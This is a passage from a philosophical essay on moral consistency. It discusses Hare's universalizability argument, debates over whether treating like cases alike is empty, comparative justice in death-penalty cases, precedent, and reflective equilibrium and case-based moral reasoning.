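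Hare also tries to rule out B's other ways of escaping the argument. If B says that he ought to jail A but that C ought not to jail B, even though the cases do not differ, Hare replies that B has stopped offering a moral justification. If B grants that C "ought" to jail him but does not mean this as guidance for C, then "ought" in that sense gives B no guidance about A either. Hare expects most people in B's position to argue instead that the facts of the two cases differ, perhaps because A gambled his money away and B lost his through illness. That is a good reply, as long as B would let the difference count against him if he had been the gambler.

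Pigden (1996), in *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, describes a problem with this argument that Hare himself had noticed. A guilty prisoner can challenge the judge to accept "Let me be imprisoned if I am in the prisoner's shoes". She won't want to accept that, so it seems she can never sentence anybody. Hare's solution is to consult everyone the decision affects. The judge must also ask whether she can accept "Let me be robbed if the prisoner goes free and I am one of his victims", and she should choose the act to which the affected parties object least strongly overall. This allows judges to sentence people, and it turns the method into a form of utilitarianism. Pigden, citing a critic named Roxbee Cox, asks whether Hare derived utilitarianism from the concepts or assumed it to rescue them. The suspicion is fair, since nothing in lines 1 to 6 explains how to weigh one person's refusal against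 another's.

### A rule of language or a moral demand?

Line 2 depends on Hare's claim that universalizability is part of what "ought" means. Alasdair MacIntyre thinks Hare has written one kind of morality into the definition, that of liberals who want a single standard for everyone. Some of MacIntyre's evidence comes from people who judge for themselves alone, such as a pacifist who will not condemn those who fight, and belongs with Winch's. MacIntyre's other evidence is that we may blame an inconsistent moralist but do not find his words meaningless. This is not very strong, because we also understand Ravi's two beliefs about taxes, even though they contradict each other.

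Lemasters, who sides with Hare, replies to the charge of liberalism that monarchists and Nazis can universalize their principles too, provided they accept being on the losing side of them. That seems right. He also says that MacIntyre never attacks the foundation of the thesis, which is that moral judgments rest on descriptive features. But someone could accept this foundation and still reject Hare's conclusion. Locke imagines a man named Nimrod Q. Poindexter who claims the right to rule because people with that name ought to rule. Hare can respond by asking whether he would obey another man of the same name. But Nimrod could answer that his name is irrelevant, and that he ought to rule because he is *himself*. Hare can deny that this is a reason only by banning reasons that refer to individuals, and Locke objects that such a ban is a moral view presented as a rule of logic.

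Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, also concludes that the thesis is not a logical one. Even if Hare is right about the word "ought", that may not achieve much. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, takes up the objection that a person might give up moralizing and start "shmoralizing", which we can take to mean judging with a word just like "ought" except that applying it in one case does not commit the person to applying it in similar cases. A definition of "ought" cannot show what is wrong with this, so Elstein looks for a defence in a Kantian account of agency.

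A less ambitious defence rests on the giving of reasons and makes no claim about the meaning of "ought". The director justified her verdict on Ines by saying that other people were in danger and there was no gentler way. Both things are equally true in the warehouse, so if they don't support the same verdict there, they were not her full reason. The same applies to a shmoralizer, as long as he keeps offering reasons. Nimrod escapes this commitment, but only because "I am myself" is a reason nobody else could weigh, and he can hardly expect it to persuade them.

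### Acts beyond duty and personal ideals

Captain Oates, a member of Scott's last Antarctic expedition, walked out into the snow to die so that his companions might have a better chance. MacIntyre says it makes no sense to claim that Oates did what he *ought* to have done, because such an act goes beyond duty. He concludes that some moral judgments are not universalizable. Lemasters answers that if Oates thought "I ought to do this", he was committed to thinking the same of anyone in a relevantly similar position.

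That is true, but it doesn't help with people who deny that Oates had any such duty. Their verdict, that the act was optional and admirable, applies to similar cases as well as any other verdict does. Another dying man in another blizzard would also do something admirable if he walked out, and nobody could condemn him for staying in the tent. Acts beyond duty are a problem only for someone who thinks that every moral judgment has to be an "ought". A harder case is the hero who insists "I had to" but would not say it of anybody else, which raises the same problem as Winch's example.

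Hare excluded personal ideals from arguments like the debtor's when they affect nobody else. Kant held that people have a duty to cultivate their talents, and he disparaged South Sea islanders who lived for enjoyment. Hare replies that a person can will that everyone lucky enough to live like that should do so. This judgment is as universal as any other, but there is no victim to change places with, so the argument from role reversal does not apply.

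### The fanatic

Some ideals harm other people. Suppose B believes that debtors deserve prison and, after thinking hard about what prison is like, says "Then let C put me there". Line 5 is now false, and B's verdicts are consistent, so whatever is wrong with him must be something other than inconsistency. Hare calls such a person a fanatic and concedes in *Freedom and Reason* that the argument cannot persuade him. His main example, in the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism*, is the fascist who overrides other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal.

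A person can be willing to suffer under her own principle without being a fanatic. In Baron's example, a person favours compulsory vaccination even though she knows she might be one of the few people the vaccine seriously harms. She has considered everyone's position, and the benefits to the many outweigh the harm. A fanatic, by contrast, would have heretics burned, even if he were one himself, although it did nobody any good.

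In 1963 Hare replied that true fanatics are rare, and that most people who talk like them have not really imagined being the victim. This is a good reply to those people, but a fanatic need not be a monster. Lemasters describes an example of Peter Singer's in which Bill is deciding whether to spend his money on luxuries or on feeding the starving. When Bill imagines starving, he cannot accept that people ought to buy luxuries instead. Someone who believes firmly enough in self-reliance can accept it and buy the luxuries, and this attitude is not especially rare.

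By 1981 Hare had a more ambitious, two-part answer. The first part is what Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, calls a "Knowledge Requirement". Hare claims that if I fully represent to myself how much someone wants his suffering to stop, I thereby acquire an equally strong preference that it should stop if I were in his place. He presents this as a conceptual truth. The second part is that an ideal is one more preference, and its weight depends only on its strength.

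Suppose B's desire to see debtors punished has a strength of 3, and A's desire to stay out of prison has a strength of 8. On Hare's account, once B fully grasps A's situation, he also has a preference of strength 8 against going to prison if he is the debtor. This outweighs his desire to see debtors punished, so he can no longer prescribe prison for everyone in A's position. He could still prescribe it only if that desire were stronger than 8. In that case, if nobody else is involved, jailing A satisfies the stronger preference and is right by Hare's utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a B as possible but improbable.

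Hare's conceptual truth, that knowing about a desire means acquiring one of equal strength, is hard to believe. Tomasz can picture himself drunk and shouting for the keys of his van, know exactly how badly he would want them, and still prefer now that his friends keep them. Hare could say that Tomasz is also counting his later, sober preferences. That may be so, but it does not establish the conceptual truth. Hare tries to guarantee the link through the word "I", which he takes to be partly prescriptive, so that supposing I am Napoleon already means siding, other things being equal, with what Napoleon wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it would be enough to imagine what it was like to *be* Napoleon, which might leave one ambivalent about the outcome of Waterloo. But ambivalence falls well short of giving Napoleon's wishes equal weight. Baron thinks that the fanatic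 can disregard the preferences he would have as a heretic, and Pigden agrees that fanaticism remains an option if Hare's conceptual truth fails.

Suppose it doesn't fail, and B does acquire the preference. He can still reject the claim that his ideal is one preference among others, because he thinks debtors deserve prison whatever anyone, including himself, prefers. Hare regards letting one's own ideals override other people's stronger desires as a kind of egoism, but that charge is odd here because B is asking C to imprison him.

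## Equal treatment: whether the requirement is empty or a matter of fairness

Suppose the director now acts on her verdicts, thanking Ines and giving Tomasz a written warning. Tomasz could tell her that one of the verdicts must be wrong, or that her reasons for approving of Ines also apply to him, but he is more likely to say that it isn't fair. He could make that complaint without caring how well she reasons, because it is about what she has done to him.

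People usually trace the principle behind this complaint to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that inequality arises when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He holds that shares should be proportional to merit, so a person with twice the merit should get twice as much. Schwarzschild's *Constitutional Law and Equality* contrasts this with the idea, which may go back to the Stoics, that all people are equal because they share a common humanity. Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* credits Aristotle with the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Peters's *Foolish Consistency* finds that attribution misleading, because equality in Aristotle only reflects a distribution that merit has already settled.

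The formula does not define merit. Aristotle noticed that democrats measured it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth and aristocrats by virtue. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that justice combines the constant precept "treat like cases alike" with "a shifting or varying criterion" for deciding which cases are alike.

Thomsen's *Concept, Principle, and Norm* uses a sentencing example to show how much depends on the criterion for treating people differently. A court adds 25 percent to the prison sentence of every offender who has a certain property, so that four years become five. The court is right to treat these offenders differently if the property is premeditation and premeditation merits the extra year, but the same increase is a flagrant case of unequal treatment if the property is having certain parents.

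### Is the principle a tautology?

Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that the precept "people who are alike are entitled to be treated alike" adds nothing once we have a criterion for who is alike. Peters illustrates the argument with a statute that entitles people to practise law if and only if they pass the bar exam. Whether two candidates, X and Y, are alike for this purpose depends only on their exam results, because the statute makes the result the ground of the entitlement. Calling X and Y alike therefore means that both are entitled to practise or that neither is. The precept then becomes "people who are identically entitled to a treatment are identically entitled to that treatment", which is true but unhelpful. The statute and Y's result already determine whether Y may practise, without any comparison with X. Westen also thought that talk of equality causes confusion,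 and wanted lawyers and philosophers to give it up.

Erwin Chemerinsky, one of the critics Peters answers, replied with cases in which equality seems indispensable. In one, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors refuses a laundry permit to every Chinese applicant and grants one to 79 of 80 white applicants. Peters responds that the refusals are wrong because the board denied people a benefit for being Chinese, which would be unjust however it treated others. He seems right about why the refusals were wrong, but it took a comparison to reveal the reason. A single refusal would be weak evidence of discrimination, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for refusing every Chinese applicant while approving almost every white one.

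Westen's argument also works best where a statute supplies the rule, but moral judges often have no agreed rule to start from. The onlooker at the firm could tell that Ines and Tomasz must get the same verdict before she knew which verdict it was, much as one can know that two copies of an exam have the same right answers without knowing the answers. She does need some view about which features could matter, but a list of such features is much less than a rule. The precept is therefore redundant only for someone who already knows the correct verdict on each case.

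This reply depends on comparing cases by their features. Thomsen instead defines two cases as alike when the same actions are permissible in both, since comparing features might require a court to treat two cases differently merely because different facts led to the same result. On his definition, nobody could recognize like cases without first knowing what is permissible in each, which is the position Westen describes.

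Peters agrees with Westen about the traditional principle but thinks its defenders have another one in mind: the mere fact that one person has received a certain treatment is a reason to give the same treatment to anyone identically situated. Suppose X fails the bar exam but is admitted because of a clerk's mistake, and Y then fails with exactly the same score. The traditional principle implies only that both should have been refused, but the second principle gives Y an argument for being admitted. The second principle is not a tautology, but Peters thinks it is false.

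### Any two cases differ

The director could also avoid the precept by pointing out that the two cases differ. Ines heard the driver's confession on a Tuesday in the payroll office, and Tomasz heard the machinist's on a Thursday by the loading bay. No two cases match in every detail, so a precept that covers only exact matches never applies. Thomsen answers that a difference counts only if it affects the reasons for acting one way or the other. That is correct, but the director will claim that the difference she cites affects those reasons.

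We can test the director's claim by asking whether she will apply the difference elsewhere. Suppose she says that Tomasz had promised to keep quiet and Ines hadn't. When asked, she agrees that Ines should have kept quiet if she had promised too and everything else had stayed the same, and that Tomasz could have spoken if he had promised nothing. Last year she also reprimanded a friend of hers, a forklift driver, for promising secrecy about a similar hazard and then reporting it. The difference passes the test. We may still think she is wrong, since a promise might not bind Tomasz when somebody could lose a hand, but she did not make the difference up to condemn him.

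Suppose instead she says the difference is that Tomasz reported the machinist by email, while Ines went to the manager in person. She admits that she would not have condemned Ines for sending an email, and that Tomasz would have been just as wrong if he had gone in person. This difference doesn't justify her verdicts, because they would stay the same without it. She has to find a difference that does justify them or revise one of them.

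The test exposes people who invent differences as they need them, but a judge who consistently applies a bad criterion will pass. The court that adds 25 percent to punishments for parentage would pass if it did so in every case, including those of its own relatives. We can object to that court only by arguing that parentage has no bearing on punishment, which is a moral argument rather than one about consistency. The test is also fair only if the questions hold everything else fixed, as particularists will insist, and that is easier with imagined cases than with real ones such as last year's reprimand.

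### Deserved but unequal

Perhaps Tomasz deserved his warning, but Ines deserved one too and didn't get it. Joel Feinberg's distinction between two kinds of justice helps us judge whether the director wronged Tomasz. Noncomparative justice concerns what a person is due, considered alone. Punishing an innocent person violates it, however others are treated. Comparative justice concerns how one person's treatment relates to another's. A court that punished every offender twice as severely as he deserved would violate noncomparative justice but might satisfy comparative justice. Phillip Montague, whom Thomsen cites, held that whoever gives people their due automatically meets the requirements of comparative justice too. That seems true of someone who gives everyone their due, but the director has given only Tomasz his.

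The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court set aside several death sentences, partly because only a few of the people convicted of capital crimes were sentenced to death and nobody could explain why those few were chosen. Suppose that 100 murderers deserve to die and that the state executes ten of them, chosen arbitrarily or because of their race. Ernest van den Haag, who defended capital punishment, denied that this makes the ten executions unjust. He argued that guilt is personal and that a murderer is no less guilty because other murderers escape punishment. In his view, if the state discriminates, it should execute the guilty people it now spares.

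Stephen Nathanson replied in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985) that arbitrary selection is an injustice even to people who deserve the punishment. The guilt of one of the ten may justify executing him, but it does not explain why he will die and the ninety will not, since they are guilty too. If the explanation is his race, he can complain of being singled out without claiming to be innocent or to deserve less.

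This complaint may not be comparative, since Peters could say that the state wronged the man by using race as a criterion, which is unjust regardless of how it treats others. The dispute is partly about what counts as the man's treatment. Peters (2000) distinguishes an outcome-focused conception of treatment from a holistic one, and argues that anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake must accept the holistic one. If the man's treatment includes how the state chose him, van den Haag's premise that he deserved the outcome isn't enough to show that the state treated him justly.

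Chance is a harder case than race. If the state chose the ten by an honest lottery among the 100, it would use no bad criterion, and each person would face the same 10 percent risk. The ten could still ask why the state let anything other than guilt decide, but their complaint would be much weaker.

Comparative justice does not determine which remedy the state should choose, since executing all 100 and executing none would both treat them equally. Van den Haag wanted more executions, while Nathanson thought that a state unable to apply the penalty evenly should abandon it. Nathanson also distinguished arbitrary selection among the deserving from arbitrariness in deciding who is deserving. The second is a worse problem for van den Haag because, if juries haphazardly sort similar killings into capital and non-capital ones, some of their verdicts are wrong by the error argument, and he can no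 longer assume that the ten deserve to die.

### Repeating a mistake

If bar examiners mistakenly admit X, who failed the exam, do they then have a reason to admit Y, who has the same score? Peters gives several arguments against the principle that they do. The principle makes Y's treatment depend on the order of events, since the examiners could have refused her without unfairness if she had applied before X. It would also carry the cause of the original mistake into later decisions. Peters imagines a judge who lets a woman's bad claim go ahead because he finds her attractive. If the next judge allows a man's equally bad claim for the sake of equality, the outcome of the man's case depends partly on the woman's looks. The principle also seems to contradict itself, because admitting Y would treat her like X but unlike the failed candidates whom the examiners rightly refused.

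Thomsen responds to the last point by suggesting that the reason to copy a treatment should be proportional to the share of like cases that received it. This saves the principle from contradiction, but it can work against Y. If the examiners refused 499 of 500 candidates with that score, equality counts heavily in favour of refusing Y.

Thomsen's own objection adapts a familiar argument against equality of welfare, the levelling-down objection, which says that making the better-off worse off improves nothing if nobody benefits. He imagines a court that treats every case equally unjustly until, through a series of unnoticed mistakes, it handles one case as it should. The outcome is the same as it would have been otherwise, so nobody is better or worse off. Thomsen thinks the court had no reason to treat that case as unjustly as the rest, although an anonymous reviewer of his paper disagreed.

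Thomsen also considers a case that Alfonso Ruiz Miguel constructed to support the opposite view. The rules of an office say that applicants must wait a day for a certificate, but the staff usually produce one in five minutes. A man argues with the official, who tells him to come back tomorrow. This looks unfair even though the official has followed the rule. Thomsen agrees that something is wrong but attributes it to the official's malice, the man's public humiliation, and his being left worse off than everyone else.

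Thomsen's court is a convincing example of an injustice that nobody has reason to repeat. Executing one innocent man gives a state no reason to execute another. It is less clear that the objection applies to mistakes in a person's favour. Suppose two people commit the same offence and both deserve four months in prison, but the first gets three. Giving the second three months as well would do little harm to anyone, and many people would feel it was fairer. Y's case is different because the favour would harm her future clients. Most civil lawsuits are like hers, because whatever a court wrongly gives one side it takes from the other.

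The examiners can consistently refuse Y if they hold that nobody with that score should practise and that admitting X was therefore a mistake. They would be inconsistent only if they called both decisions correct. People therefore never have to repeat a mistake to be consistent, though they often have to admit they made one.

Judges do not always know which decision was the mistake, and some defenders of precedent rely on this. They start from a weaker principle, that if a court decided the first of two like cases correctly, it is unfair to decide the second differently. Let *p* be the probability that the earlier decision was right and *q* the probability that the court's present judgment is right. Let *C* be the value of a correct decision and *F* the additional value of a fair one. Following the earlier decision has an expected value of *p*(*C* + *F*), because it achieves fairness only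 if that decision was right. Departing from it has an expected value of *qC*. So the court should follow the earlier decision if

*F* > *C*(*q*/*p* − 1)

If the two judgments are equally reliable, any positive value for fairness is enough. If *q* is 0.55 and *p* is 0.45, the value of fairness has to be more than about 22 percent of the value of correctness.

This argument is good for a court that cannot reopen the first case, but much weaker for the director, who can. If she decides the warning was right, she can withdraw her thanks and warn Ines too. Her present judgment then has an expected value of *q*(*C* + *F*), and fairness is no longer a reason to favour the earlier verdict.

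There are also practical reasons to follow earlier decisions. Kenneth Winston argued that treating like cases alike can be beneficial in some contexts, and Thomsen himself defends it as a working norm. It saves deliberation and lets a judge draw on the conclusions of many earlier judges. If three judges each have a 60 percent chance of being right and decide independently, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. This gain disappears if the second and third copy the first, so agreement among judges becomes weaker evidence that they are right as they follow the norm more faithfully.

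### Asking for a reason

Y wants to be a lawyer, and she also wants to know why X is one. The examiners can answer her question without admitting her, by telling her that they admitted X through a clerical error and explaining what they mean to do about it. She may be disappointed, but their reason does not depend on who she is. The official in the certificate office has no such reason to give the man, because his honest answer would be that he was annoyed.

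The UK Constitutional Law Association's *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review* (2020) makes a similar distinction. It treats the demand that officials justify differences in treatment as essential to justice, because that demand presupposes that people are moral equals. It does not say the same of equalizing treatment for its own sake, which officials could do by treating everyone equally badly or by repeating a known wrong. English law gives little support to the claim to equal results. Perry, writing on consistency in administrative law, cites the view that courts will not strike down a decision merely because an official decided a like case differently, though they are more willing to consider the argument that the difference made the decision unreasonable.

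A right to a reason can still lead to a right to the same benefit. If the director can find no relevant difference and still thinks that Ines acted permissibly, she has no ground for warning Tomasz and must withdraw the warning. If she concludes that both of them acted wrongly, he can no longer demand this on the ground that Ines was in the right. He can still ask why only he was warned, and the director can respond by warning Ines too or by letting them both off. Sometimes there is no further reason to choose one decision over another, as when several sentences for an offence are all permissible. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, looks for the principle's distinctive role in such decisions.

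## Reflective equilibrium and reasoning from one case to another

The director can find no relevant difference between Ines and Tomasz, so she has to change one of her verdicts, but she has no basis yet for choosing which. She could consult a moral theory if she had one she trusted more than the verdicts, but few people do. Moral philosophers usually advise someone in her position to start from the verdicts she has, look for principles that would explain them, and revise both until they fit. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace this method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls brought it into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium.

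### Rawls's procedure

Rawls begins with considered judgments, which are verdicts formed in conditions that favour good judgment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the judge should have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. She should be reasonably well informed and not frightened or upset, and she should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also set aside verdicts in which the judge has little confidence. This exclusion is harder to defend, because someone with far-right views may feel a faint and confused attraction to equality, and the rule would discard the judgments that might have corrected him.

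The judge then looks for principles that would yield her verdicts, explain them, and extend to cases she has not thought about. The director might try "one may break a confidence when there is no gentler way to prevent serious harm to others". This permits both Ines and Tomasz to speak, so the director must either reject the principle or change her verdict on Tomasz. Suppose she changes the verdict, but then notices that her principle would also let a priest report what he hears in confession. If she can't accept that, she will amend the principle. She has reached reflective equilibrium when her principles and verdicts agree and she sees no reason to revise either, though a new case or argument may disturb it.

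On this view, inconsistency is a defect even before anyone knows the right answer. If Ines's case and Tomasz's share every feature that the director thinks could matter, no principle she could accept will explain both of her verdicts. The error argument assumed that there was a correct verdict for her to miss, but this one assumes only that something more general should support her verdicts (particularists reject even that). Most defenders of the method don't exclude inconsistent verdicts at the start, because the method's purpose is to decide which ones to keep.

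### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a *narrow* equilibrium, the judge finds principles that match her initial verdicts and corrects a few irregularities. This may only make her existing prejudices more orderly. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a *wide* equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as psychology, economics and the purpose of morality. The director would have to ask what good it does to keep confidences, and whether workers stop admitting to dangerous habits once they learn that colleagues will report them. Taken literally, this method requires her to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and in practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

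Daniels added that a background theory must have some support of its own. Suppose the director defends her verdict on Tomasz with a theory of loyalty that she accepts only because it condemns him. The theory then gives her verdict no extra support.

Peter Singer has called wide reflective equilibrium close to vacuous because its defenders respond to every criticism by adding the criticism to the list of things to consider. T. M. Scanlon grants most of this but answers that the method still rules out declaring any class of moral judgments justified in advance or excluding any class of considered judgments from the process. The method therefore has at least one serious opponent in Hare, who wanted to exclude people's considered judgments because he thought they might be mere prejudice.

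### How much coherence should a judge want?

Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, gives three requirements that a moral theory must meet to be coherent:

1. *Consistency*: its principles never give conflicting directives, even in cases that will never arise.
2. *Connectedness*: a path of justification links each principle to all the others.
3. *Completeness*: it answers every moral question that it recognizes as legitimate.

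These three requirements concern how a theory's principles relate to one another, so a theory could meet them all even if no one found any of its verdicts attractive. Utilitarianism meets them easily, because its one first principle settles every conflict, justifies every lower rule and answers every question. A theory with several first principles has more trouble, because it needs a priority rule if they can conflict. If that rule justifies the principles, it becomes the real first principle, and if it only ranks them, they remain unconnected.

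Sayre-McCord argues that our working theories must be consistent, but that coherence is an ideal to aim at and not a requirement. He thinks the correct theory is probably coherent, but that any theory we develop will fall short of it. He also argues that any two different coherent theories of the same subject are incompatible, because both answer every question and somewhere they give different answers or different reasons. So if the correct theory is coherent, a coherent theory of ours will contradict it. A theory that is only consistent can leave hard questions open and may contain nothing false.

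The argument is valid, but it proves less than it seems to. A complete theory is incompatible with the truth whether it gets one question in a thousand wrong or nine hundred, yet one might reasonably prefer the theory with a single error to a cautious theory that answers only ten questions. The problem also arises only for complete theories. The director can still look for principles that support one another, as long as she doesn't pretend that they settle every question.

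### Scoring an equilibrium

Terms like "fit" and "mutual support" are vague, and some critics have doubted that anyone could make them precise. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, constructed a formal model to answer them. It represents a topic as a fixed set of sentences, together with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and they may contain hidden contradictions. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores her position on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

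- *Account*, A = 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. *D* adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has taken no position.
- *Systematicity*, S = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)², where *k* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
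- *Faithfulness*, F = 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of her original commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted sum. In their main examples Beisbart and colleagues used

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F

In one example with seven sentences, principle P implies *a*, *b* and *c* and rules out *d*, while principle Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* and rules out *b*. A person starts out accepting *a*, *b*, *c* and Q, which is inconsistent because Q rules out *b*. If she adopts P as her theory and changes nothing else, *D* is 1.6 and her total is 0.982. If she then gives up Q and accepts everything that P implies, she loses a little faithfulness, but her theory now accounts for all her commitments and the total rises to 0.998. Building on Q would also have removed the contradiction, but she would have had to give up both *a* and *b*, and the total would have been 0.992,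 so she keeps *b* and rejects Q.

In the simulated process, the person alternates between choosing the best theory for her commitments and the best commitments for her theory, and stops when neither step changes anything. The score never falls, and the process always ends. From 500 random starting points, 95 percent of runs ended at the highest score available. In three quarters of those runs, the theory implied all the person's commitments and nothing else.

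The model leaves open how much a contradiction matters. If faithfulness gets all the weight, someone with contradictory commitments already has the highest possible score and has no reason to change them. A contradiction lowers the score only through the account measure, and only because Beisbart and colleagues stipulate that theories must be consistent. They also make consistency a separate condition of equilibrium. The model therefore shows that people can follow the method without confusion, but it assumes that consistency matters and gives doubters no independent reason to accept this. It also covers only narrow equilibrium and treats all commitments as equally firm.

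### Comparing cases without a principle

People often discover and remove an inconsistency without stating any principle. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this "moral consistency reasoning", and Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, sets out their account of it. In outline:

1. Two cases seem alike in every way that matters morally.
2. The judge's responses to them clash, meaning that they would lead to incompatible acts if the two cases were one.
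3. She looks for a morally relevant difference.
4. If she thinks of one, she tests it on further cases.
5. If no difference survives, she revises the less tenable response.

Campbell and Kumar offer this both as psychology and as advice. They think the judge's responses come from fast, emotional reactions, and that she uses slower thinking to notice the likeness between cases and propose differences. She then checks each proposed difference against her reactions. If it doesn't seem to matter, the inconsistency makes her uncomfortable and she wants to get rid of it.

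Paulo works through the steps with Singer's best-known example, from 1972. You pass a pond in which a child is drowning, and you can save the child at the cost of a new suit. Most people think you must. Many of them also think you may spend your spare money on luxuries, even if it could feed a starving child in a distant famine. In both cases you can help a child in need at a small sacrifice, yet these people judge helping to be required in the first case and optional in the second.

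Distance is the obvious difference between the pond and famine relief. To test whether it matters, suppose the pond is in another country and you can drain it by remote control, again for the price of a suit. If you still think you must save the child, distance was not what mattered. Perhaps it matters that nobody else can reach the pond in time, whereas millions of people could give to the starving. Singer tested this by adding other people around the pond who do nothing, and he thought their failure to help leaves your obligation unchanged. If you agree, and no other difference occurs to you, you should give up the judgment that giving to famine relief is optional.

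A difference that is harder to dismiss is that you ruin only one suit by saving the child in the pond, but after you feed one starving child there will be another tomorrow. We can test whether this matters by imagining that you find a child in the pond every morning on your way to work. Some people will say that you must wade in every time. Others will think that you may stop once you have given up a great deal, and they can consistently say the same about famine relief. But even they think that you must save the first child, so they can't use this difference to excuse someone who has never given anything.

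### From comparisons to rules

Campbell and Kumar's main example comes from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The mother feared the Nazis would kill her whole family if they found him there, and she reluctantly concluded that the family should hand him over. Her son Marius asked what another family ought to do if he were in the same trouble in Oslo. She could not accept that the other family should surrender Marius, and she saw no relevant difference between him and Jan, so she decided her family had to help Jan.

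The mother could use this kind of reasoning to decide which verdict to give up, but it gave her no rule to apply to the next stranger. Paulo wants to add rules, made the way common law courts make them. A court answers the legal question a case raises, and its decision follows from that answer, which later courts can use. The mother's question is whether a family may sacrifice a stranger to protect itself. In Paulo's reconstruction, she ends up with the rule that putting one's family at risk is justified when necessary to help someone in unprovoked danger, as long as there is a considerable chance of helping without sacrificing the family. The rule is tentative, and further comparisons may narrow it.

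Joseph Raz gave two requirements for narrowing a rule in this way, which lawyers call distinguishing. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case. Suppose the director has adopted the rule that one may break a confidence when there is no gentler way to prevent serious harm to others. The firm's counsellor then reports something an employee told her in a session, and the director thinks this was wrong. The director can add "unless keeping confidences is part of the listener's job". The narrower rule still permits Ines to speak, so it meets both requirements.

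The exception "unless the listener works in the warehouse" also meets Raz's conditions. These conditions keep a new rule consistent with the original decision, but they don't distinguish a good exception from an invented one. To do that, the director has to compare cases again and ask whether she would condemn Ines if Ines moved to the warehouse. The conditions also protect the original decision even if it was a mistake, because every later version of the rule has to justify it.

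Comparisons often support several rules. Kumar and May's *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* describes Singer's argument as resting on the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. That could require people to give until they were nearly as badly off as those they were helping. Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond supports a much weaker principle equally well, that we ought to prevent great harm when we can do so with little sacrifice.

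### Which verdict should give way?

Singer expects his readers to be surer that they must save the child drowning in the pond than that they may buy luxuries, and so to revise their verdict on the luxuries. A reader who is surer that he may buy luxuries can reason the other way and conclude, just as consistently, that he may let the child drown.

Confidence in a judgment is a poor guide if it has the wrong source. Paulo says that the Norwegian mother was much more certain about Marius than about Jan, but she was certain because she loved Marius. Rawls's conditions count against both of her verdicts, since fear for her family influenced her verdict about Jan and attachment to her son influenced her verdict about Marius. Her love for Marius may still have helped her see what was at stake for Jan. The conditions are more useful to Singer's reader. He gains nothing by judging that people must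 save drowning children, but the judgment that he may keep his money is very convenient for him. That convenience is a reason to distrust the second judgment, though it doesn't prove it false.

When a principle clashes with a verdict on a case, philosophers nearly always keep the verdict, and ordinary people often shift towards it too. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which participants tended to agree strongly that one should always do whatever saves the most lives, but became less confident after reading about killing one patient and using his organs to save five. Singer, however, distrusts some verdicts on cases. People are more reluctant to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley towards him, and Singer thinks this reluctance evolved in response to the kinds of violence our ancestors met. If he is right, it is hard to see why the difference between pushing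 and diverting should matter morally. A defender of wide equilibrium can accept this explanation as a background theory and give such verdicts less weight.

The director can add a second mistake by revising the wrong judgment. If Ines and Tomasz were both permitted to speak, her only mistake so far is condemning Tomasz. Clearing him would correct it, but condemning Ines too would leave the director wrong about both, and comparing the cases would no longer reveal the mistakes because the two judgments would match.

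If she has some idea of how reliable each verdict is, she can do better than guess. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time in cases like Ines's, but only 60 percent of the time in cases like Tomasz's, because she judges people she dislikes carelessly. Assume that the two cases really are alike, that "permitted" and "forbidden" are the only possible verdicts, and that her mistakes are independent. The chance of being right about Ines and wrong about Tomasz is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Since her verdicts do clash, one of these must have happened, and the probability that she is right about Ines is 0.36/0.42, or about 86 percent. The expected number of mistakes in the pair is:

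| What the director does | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Clears Tomasz | 0.29 |
| Keeps both verdicts | 1 |
| Condemns Ines | 1.71 |

Often she will have no such figures. She could toss a coin, but Millgram (2026), in *A Life Hack with a Future*, a draft book, explains why that would waste the discovery. He thinks that the pressure to remove inconsistencies drives inference. Someone might believe *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but also believe not-*q*. If she resolves the conflict by replacing not-*q* with *q*, she has inferred *q*. More importantly, the pressure makes people investigate. They check their sources, run experiments and sometimes revise their concepts. In one of his examples, the belief that a restaurant devoted to local food can't be a chain conflicts with the belief that any successful restaurant can become one. The company Eataly found a way to be a chain devoted to local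 food.

The director might similarly notice that "breaking a confidence" covers both gossiping about a colleague and telling the one person who can remove a danger. If she condemned Tomasz because she thought of him as a gossip, she now has reason to reconsider that verdict. Millgram adds that people demand consistency only within one mind because reconciling everyone's beliefs would take more computation than is possible.

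### Coherent but monstrous views

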